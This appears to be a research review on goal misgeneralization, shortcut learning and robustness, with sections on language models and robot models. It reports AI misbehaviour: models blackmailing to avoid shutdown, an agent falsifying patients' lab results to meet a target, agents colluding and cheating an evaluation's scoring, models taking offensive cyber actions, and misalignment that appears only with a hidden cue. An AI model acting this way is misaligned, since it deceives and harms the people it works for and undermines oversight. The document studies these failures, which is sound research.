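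The preference for A sometimes spread beyond math. On 50 questions about biology, computer science, logic, management and chemistry, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the random seed, compared with 24% to 32% after control training. Mishra and colleagues treat this small test as showing only the direction of the effect.

The researchers also gave the model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was labeled A and in none when it was labeled B. So the model had no preference for harm, although a test that always labeled the harmful option A would have suggested one. The result comes from a single prompt, and the researchers selected the most susceptible model.

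They then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled answer options. Some almost stopped using the shortcut, but others kept it, especially outside math. In two of its three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. A developer who checked only math could overestimate how well the correction had worked. Brown and Young's maze agents likewise kept goals from an earlier stage of training.

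The training may have made the shortcut unusually easy to learn, because in the first stage the models answered with only a letter and couldn't work out the problem in writing. Mishra and colleagues also didn't measure how well each model copes with reworded problems. That measurement would show whether the models that cope best with rewording are also the ones that resist the shortcut.

### Misbehavior that needs a cue

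In their work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 20% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

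The training examples were bad, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. But it gives researchers a model they know is misaligned, so they can check which tests detect the misalignment. Ordinary questions reveal this model's misbehavior. Its accuracy also dropped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Dubiński and colleagues found that each of several proposed remedies could make a model pass such tests without fully removing the problem. Two add harmless data, one by mixing it with the bad data and the other by using it in a later round of training. Others change the prompts in the training data to make the bad behavior look acceptable, for instance by having the user request insecure code for a class.

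The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. The rates in the table are averages over all eight questions, except those for the fish recipes, which come from one question.

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
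|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
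| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Without the cue, both models stayed below the rates in the fourth column, even with 90% insecure code in the mixture. They would have scored well on a test with many ordinary questions.

The recipe experiment shows most clearly how misalignment spread. In the training data, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and no other recipe did, so a model could have matched the data exactly by poisoning only fish recipes. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to questions about fishing trips, seafood dinners and the maritime industry. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is unrelated to the sea, was the same as before fine-tuning.

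The remedies helped somewhat. After 10,000 harmless chats, misbehavior was rare even with the cue, which also made it hard to detect. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 independent answers has about a two-in-three chance of containing no misaligned ones. Even a tester who knew the cue would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Dubiński and colleagues argue that a developer who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like is unlikely to guess the cue.

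Some cues would be very hard to guess. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer, together with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a test question included that instruction and asked for the model's name, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time.

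To prevent this, the researchers used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the unwanted behavior. When every training example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler in an ordinary test. When the researchers included the instruction again at test time, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time. They also did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in their random seed.

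Two changes to inoculation prompting weakened such cues. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers written by another model, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the open-ended questions when the inoculation instruction was present. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But adding empty reasoning markers alone reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself can't account for most of the drop.

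Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, with cues from data they had chosen. For deployed models, the artificial look of a test could also be a cue. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) cites extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial evaluations from real use, and predicts that more capable models will notice more of the differences between their training tasks and the tasks people give them.

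### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

Work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues summarize, comes closer to real training. The researchers took models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more broadly, then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents.

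The misbehavior began with a flawed reward, so it wasn't goal misgeneralization. The later safety training is more relevant because its feedback on chats was meant to teach good behavior everywhere, but a model that behaves well only in chats can get the same feedback. Testing the model on reworded chat prompts wouldn't have revealed the remaining misbehavior, which occurred in another kind of task.

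Inoculation prompting worked much better in this setting than in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The models learned from their own outputs, with written reasoning, and reward hacking may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code is. The tests also left out the inoculation instruction, so they couldn't show whether it had become a cue.

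### Training on reasons

Good behavior can carry over from chat to tasks with tools if the chats teach the right things. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. They considered whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, whether other training had caused it, or whether the safety training had failed to cover such situations.

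They think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. In a dramatic scenario outside that data, the model may have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text, which includes many stories about rogue AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, the failure resembles goal misgeneralization, since the feedback was correct but didn't cover the new situation. But the bad behavior would have come from earlier training rather than from a proxy learned in safety training.

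The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three sets of scenarios, which gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
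| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with such discussions | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in situations close to the test made surprisingly little difference. Explaining the reasons for the action helped much more. The most efficient data were chats in which the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice, although these differed most from the test, where the model itself can act.

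The model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior than the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on such scenarios reduced misbehavior in the test but not in separate audits.

Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike Claude Opus 4.5, was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test. Both models did very well on the test, and Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a difference their test scores didn't show. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the scenarios.

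A good test score is weaker evidence if the model was trained on the same kind of scenario. A low rate of blackmail would otherwise suggest that the model behaves well under temptation in general, but after such training, the model may only have learned to recognize this kind of temptation.

The benefit of advice depended almost entirely on how the researchers produced it. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, almost as often as with no additional training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles works better than showing actions alone. But the rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons produced the benefit.

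In another experiment, more variety helped even though it had little to do with the test. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats, but kept the user's requests the same. The tools were never useful for answering those requests. Misbehavior in the tempting scenarios still fell faster during training than with the plain chats. The effect was small, but it is the best evidence in these experiments that training on superficially different situations can improve behavior in a distinguishing one. However, some of the new instructions tried to justify the user's harmful request, so the added variety wasn't entirely superficial.

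These results come from one company, mostly on its small and medium-sized models. The tests cover a limited set of fictional scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in other scenarios. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards reward hacking.

### Stories and documents about good AI

Before training a model on conversations, developers can also try to change how it expects an AI system to behave. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

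OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, and another on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose the wrong one. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

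The researchers tested the copies on tasks that were progressively less similar to the documents. On multiple-choice questions about the scenarios that had inspired the documents, the copy trained on documents about good behavior ranked first and the copy trained on documents about bad behavior ranked last, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In more realistic chats, the two copies trained on additional documents scored about the same on most tests. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

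A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have concluded that the good examples had worked. Surprisingly, the copy trained on bad examples did at least as well in chat as the copy with no additional documents, and sometimes much better. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whether the examples were good or bad.

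These findings don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the experiments differed in several ways. Anthropic's documents described a whole character and its principles, while OpenAI's described a choice between two actions in a particular situation. Anthropic also followed its documents with general chat data or safety training, which may have helped the model apply what it had read. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the different results, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic reduced misbehavior with only 14 million tokens of stories. On blackmail, the one test that both companies used in some form, OpenAI's copy trained on good examples behaved better than its copy trained on bad ones.

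### Fixing known failures

Improvements carry over more reliably when developers know which failure they want to fix and have several ways to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with users who try to get around safety rules. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

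The best methods also reduced misbehavior on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Using several benchmarks may have helped, because a trick that works on only one scores lower. But each search targeted a single named failure. The results are therefore closer to Wenzel and colleagues' finding that accuracy on some unfamiliar image sets predicts accuracy on others for the same task than to evidence that a model has the intended goal in every task.

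Shaping a model's character as a whole has proved harder. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This general assessment, which is not a measured rate, appeared seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so Anthropic's interpretability team evidently didn't consider the problem solved despite the successes in that work.

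## Robot and language agents compared across benchmarks and in use

A robot can cope with new lighting, new backgrounds and reworded instructions and still do a different task from the one requested. In simulated tests, one of the robot models least affected by rewording completed its old training task 79% of the time when researchers asked for a different one. Comparisons of released language models are harder to interpret because the models' scores depend heavily on general capability and on which company trained them.

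### Changing the scene and the wording

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the can of soup in the basket", and output a robot's movements. They learn largely from demonstrations. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where objects start. A model can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorized movements.

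*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven aspects of these tasks and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of three of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Layout of the objects | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
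| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |

All of these changes are made artificially in a simulator, though some, such as moving the camera, imitate natural shifts. A high score can also come from an extra camera. OpenVLA-OFT has a second one on the robot's wrist, and a version without it scored only 16.8% when the main camera moved.

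Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training.

Some of the same models did much worse on LIBERO-PRO. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object more than 0.2 units in the simulator, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still had some success at shifts of up to about 0.4 units. The robots often reached for the place where the object had been in training, even when the researchers had removed it.

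Yet π0 scored 70.4% when Fei and colleagues changed the layout. That score averages tests that add irrelevant objects and tests that move the target. Several models, including π0, lost little from the first change and much more from the second, so the average understates their failure when the target moves, which matters most. The two benchmarks may also move objects by different distances.

### How ignoring an instruction looks like robustness

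Rewording an instruction reduced success by an average of 25.3 points across the ten models, a smaller drop than for any other change except a new background. Fei and colleagues doubted that the smaller drop reflected a good grasp of language. Keyword matching also seemed unlikely, because some of the new instructions replaced the key words, for instance by calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food".

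They then gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and it did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking up different groceries. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually fetched the original object.

Rewording an instruction doesn't affect a robot that ignores instructions. In most LIBERO scenes, the demonstrations showed only one task, so the intended goal, "do what the instruction asks", and the proxy goal, "do the task that goes with this scene", called for the same movements. They still do when the instruction is reworded, but not when it asks for a different object. Rewording even favors a robot that learned the proxy goal, because one that uses the instruction may misunderstand an odd phrase.

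On some benchmarks, models score almost as well without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them.

Models differ in how much they ignore language, though, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all models ignore instructions is too broad. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from ordinary LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, but π0 succeeded only 18.5%. On the tasks that share one scene, where only the instruction identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 10.0%.

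Fang and colleagues also built 50 tasks in which the robot must do something new in a familiar scene. The table compares results on these tasks with overall scores on LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus score for π0.5 comes from the comparison in *ΔWAM*.

| Model | LIBERO-Plus score | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
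| π0 | 53.6% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT was 16 points more robust than π0 but touched the requested object only a sixth as often. The most robust model, π0.5, was also the best at following new requests, though only slightly better than π0. Three models are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, but OpenVLA-OFT and π0 show that the model with the higher robustness score can be the one that follows instructions less often.

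The last column is strong evidence of misdirected skill, because completing the old task requires finding, grasping and placing an object. If the demonstrations were correct, this closely resembles goal misgeneralization. Some failures on the new requests could still come from a lack of skill. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from one group of scenes and repeated the same requests. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, so the robots could do some of the tasks they had failed, but they still failed most of the time even with the old target gone.

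More varied training data doesn't necessarily reduce goal misgeneralization. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with new cameras, lighting, backgrounds and wording. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But they made these demonstrations by replaying the original movements in altered scenes, so the data contained no new pairings of scene and task. Like varied CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end, the demonstrations did not discourage the model from relying on the proxy.

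### Reacting to the instruction in the wrong way

A robot can also respond to its instruction and still pursue the wrong target. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by recording where the robot's gripper first closed. When the researchers asked for a different object in a familiar scene, three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, moved the gripper to the location from the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, usually, π0.5 moved it to where the requested object had been during training.

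A developer who checked only whether the robot's behavior changed with the instruction would have approved π0, because its shortcut shows only when the requested object is somewhere new. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at that object's original location. The exception, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

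The instruction can influence π0.5's movements directly or by affecting how the network processes the image. When the object had been moved, blocking the direct influence raised successful reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200, under a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct influence blocked. Ordinary tests therefore gave almost no sign of this influence, although it often sent the robot to the wrong place once the object had moved.

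Individual words can have similar effects. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged colored objects so that color no longer indicated position. The model GR00T-N1.6 followed instructions about position 100% of the time and instructions about color 5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was. As with Colored MNIST, a score so far below chance indicates that the model consistently followed a wrong rule.

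### Safety scores and general capability

The problem with language models is that a more capable model tends to score better on many tests at once, including tests presented as measures of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. They found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

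The pattern has exceptions. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) report that scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, closely tracked capability in that analysis. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures unethical behavior and power-seeking in text games, were negatively correlated with capability. They also cite a later benchmark, MASK, on which honesty did not correlate with general capability. Whether capable models look safer can therefore depend on which safety test a researcher chooses.

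Petrova and Burden's own benchmark has 904 scenarios that put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user with a failing business plan cites their experience as an entrepreneur to get the model to drop its criticism. The scenarios cover 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers of 24 models from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores.

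"Robustness" in this benchmark means resistance to attack. The scenarios test whether a model withstands attempts to bypass its safety training, including attempts to write the beginning of its answer for it, and whether it prioritizes conflicting instructions correctly. They don't measure how a model copes with natural distribution shift, such as a new group of users with ordinary requests.

Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on others. The average correlation between two behaviors was 0.54, and 95% of the correlations were positive. A single factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Petrova and Burden suggest that this factor could predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested, but they didn't check this on new kinds of behavior.

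Measures of resistance to attack fit this pattern to different degrees. General adversarial robustness correlated at 0.80 with the common factor, but resistance to a prewritten beginning correlated at only 0.49 and ranking instructions correctly at 0.43. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the three with the best overall scores.

The common factor also had a correlation of 0.72 with a measure of general capability, among the 19 models that had one. A rough calculation shows how much of the agreement capability could explain. A typical behavior has a correlation of about 0.74 with the common factor. If capability affects behaviors only through that factor, its correlation with a typical behavior is 0.74 × 0.72, or about 0.53. The partial correlation between two such behaviors, after removing capability, is then

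(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.36.

So capability probably explains a good part of the agreement but not all of it.

Shared training could explain much of the rest. The 24 models come from only nine companies, and models from the same company tend to resemble each other. Anthropic's three models ranked first, second and fourth, while Mistral's three took the last three places. If one company trains its models to be both honest and careful with private data, and another trains little for either, the two behaviors will correlate across their models even if training one behavior has no effect on the other. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. Also, 24 models is a small sample for an analysis of 37 behaviors.

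How models respond to the prospect of shutdown is the only behavior that does not fit the common factor; its correlation with the factor was −0.11. A high score on this behavior means accepting shutdown, so the negative correlation suggests that better models are slightly more inclined to preserve themselves. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, but the correlation is too close to zero for either interpretation to be secure.

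### Breaking rules to reach a target

Petrova and Burden mostly test conversations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives agents tasks on a simulated computer, with a performance target that is easiest to meet by breaking a rule. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 patients who did not qualify and described the changes as data corrections.

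Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive. A later revision of the benchmark tested 12 models, including several from 2026, and a panel of four language models judged their conduct. The share of runs with intentional violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs.

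Stronger models didn't reliably break fewer rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B both had a rate of 43.8%. The larger Qwen3.6 model behaved safely in 13 cases where the smaller one didn't, and did worse in only one. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model did worse than its 20-billion-parameter one in ten cases and better in four, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

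The larger OpenAI model's failures still show how skill can lead to violations. It examined its tools closely enough to find settings that would produce the desired result, while the smaller model ran the tools unchanged and accepted the answer. In Shah and colleagues' grid game, the agent's skill at destroying monsters similarly exposed its misplaced preference for shields.

Newer versions weren't consistently safer either. Among nine product families, the rate fell in five and rose in four. Only two changes clearly exceeded sampling error, and both were increases, of 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

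Most violations occurred even though the model could recognize them as wrong. When the researchers asked each model to judge its own record, seven of the 11 models with violations identified at least 82% of their violations as unethical. A test of ethical knowledge would therefore miss many of these failures.

A low violation rate can also come from a lack of skill. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 16.2%, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5.5. But its average severity score was higher, at 1.68 versus 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 5. Since intentional violations score at least 3, Llama's runs without them must have averaged between about 1.0 and 1.4, and GPT-5.5's at most about 0.1. Scores of 1 and 2 cover behavior such as negligence and failing to finish a task after considering misconduct, so some of Llama's apparent restraint may be carelessness or indecision.

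Agents' good conduct in one situation was a poor predictor of their conduct in a similar one. In two scenarios with nearly identical tools and steps, agents analyzed experimental data, checked whether it met statistical thresholds and wrote a report. Models falsified or manipulated the results in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A developer who had tested only the grant scenario would have greatly underestimated the rate in the journal scenario.

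Models also differed in how they handled ordinary faults, such as a wrong file path or out-of-date documentation. Some investigated, and others made things up. On a test that counted only completed tasks, making things up could look like robustness.

These results don't show goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. The agents' instructions included both the target and the rules, and nobody outside the companies knows whether training rewarded similar violations. If it did, the cause would be closer to reward hacking. Li and colleagues also warn that their scenarios can't show how often agents break rules in actual use.

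### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent could begin with the right goal and gradually lose it. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied this in tasks that ran to more than 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that they considered their test too simple for models of its strength. Low drift on this test therefore doesn't show that newer models would keep their goals in harder work.

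The goals in these experiments came from written instructions rather than training. An agent that keeps to its instructions for hours might still have learned a proxy that happens to agree with them. Persistence is also good only if the goal is good. Friedl and colleagues' agent, for example, competently pursued a proxy.

### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation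 within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

The agents stayed highly competent in a situation their developers hadn't planned for, but their goal is less clear. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that they had broken in to steal solutions. METR later concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Either motive could lead to much the same break-in, so the investigators also had to examine the agents' reasoning.

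Anthropic described its own cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models acted against real targets during exercises. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the situation wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called this behavior misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise and in some cases tried to stop the task. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

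An agent that pursues its assigned exercise too far could have learned "complete the task" when its developers wanted "complete the task within its limits". The incidents fit that description, but they also fit a training reward that favored cheating, or a model's mistaken belief that nothing it did was real. METR has called on companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them, which suggests that the causes are still largely unknown.

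The incidents also don't show how common this conduct is, since they came to light because something had gone wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it searched the records of other recent internal evaluations. Where its standard sandbox software was in use, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources, though models had made use of various configuration errors. None of these accounts gives robustness scores for the models involved, so they can't show whether models with higher scores were less likely to misbehave.

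## Evidence from inside the networks on shared mechanisms

Shortcut reliance and goal misgeneralization may both occur because training puts little pressure on a network to learn more once an easy feature works well enough. Failures on corrupted images mostly have other causes, and natural shifts produce several kinds of failure. There is therefore little reason to expect a method that helps a classifier with blurred photographs to help an agent learn the right goal.

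Researchers who only record a network's internal activity and compare it with its behavior get correlational evidence about what causes that behavior. Editing the activity or retraining part of the network gives stronger evidence, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

### Four causes of failure

| Cause | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded signal: the input has lost information | Heavy noise hides the outline of a dog | Corruption, and natural shifts such as bad weather |
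| Unfamiliar input: the information is present, but in a form absent from training | Tissue images from a new hospital have different lighting | Natural shift, and part of the failure on corrupted images |
| Wrong feature: the network represents the right feature but relies on another | A classifier detects both a bird and the water behind it, and answers according to the water | Shortcut reliance, including natural shifts that break a shortcut |
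| Wrong target: the agent perceives its situation correctly but pursues something else | A mouse detects the cheese but runs to the corner | Goal misgeneralization |

These causes can combine. For example, fog hides some details and makes the rest look unusual, and a new hospital can change both the lighting and the link between a shortcut and the diagnosis. A network may also never have learned the right feature, in which case reweighting its existing features won't help.

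### Which repairs work

Testing which repair works is one way to tell the causes apart. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each internal feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, both measured on the training images. Suppose a feature has an average of 5 and a spread of 2 in training, but an average of 3 and a spread of 1 in fog. A value of 4 is high for a foggy image, but the network converts it to (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, which later layers treat as low. Using the average and spread for foggy images instead gives (4 − 3)/1 = 1.

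In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recomputed batch normalization statistics on unlabeled corrupted images, which raised a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. This suggests that the features the network uses often survive corruption, so part of the failure comes from unfamiliar input rather than a degraded signal.

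Correlational evidence from *HOLE* (2025) fits this explanation. *HOLE* groups images by the similarity of the internal activity they produce in a network. The strongest Gaussian noise split the classes into more groups, raising the total from 33 to 128, but most groups still contained images of only one class.

Recomputing the averages lowered the error rate on ObjectNet only from 78.2% to 76.0%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem there is which features the network has learned to use, but this is weakly supported because ObjectNet images differ from the training data in many ways, and a single correction can't suit them all. Recomputing the averages also barely helped when the researchers mixed different corruptions together.

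Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of repairs in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retraining one part of a network at a time on a small labeled sample of the new data. Retraining the earliest layers worked best for corrupted images. Retraining middle layers worked best when familiar categories contained new kinds of objects, such as different vegetables, and retraining the last layer worked best when a shortcut no longer predicted the label.

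Two natural shifts needed different repairs, even though the networks had the same design. The table shows accuracy on the new data.

| Part retrained | Tissue images from a new hospital | Satellite images from other years and regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| First layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
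| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which early layers process, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings. Their experiments intervene on the network, but the best place to repair a failure isn't necessarily where it began. The results are still evidence against treating natural shift as one problem with one mechanism.

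The comparison covers only classifiers. More recent work, such as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), links kinds of shift to safety problems through conceptual argument rather than experiments on network internals. No study seems to have compared the mechanisms of corruption failures and goal misgeneralization in the same network.

### How one feature can stop another from being learned

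Shortcuts and wrong goals could share a cause in training itself. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and a feature that works well can then keep them from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, the signal used to adjust each parameter during training.

To see how it works, let m be the network's score in favor of the right answer on one training example. With the usual loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−m)), the example's push on the parameters is proportional to

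1/(1 + e^m).

The push is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and about 0.0067, about 75 times weaker, when it is confident (m = 5). If color alone makes a network confident about most digits, those digits barely push it to learn shapes.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define the effect precisely. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let z₂* be how strongly the network's output responds to a second feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

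dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two classes and two slightly coupled features, when the first feature is the stronger one.

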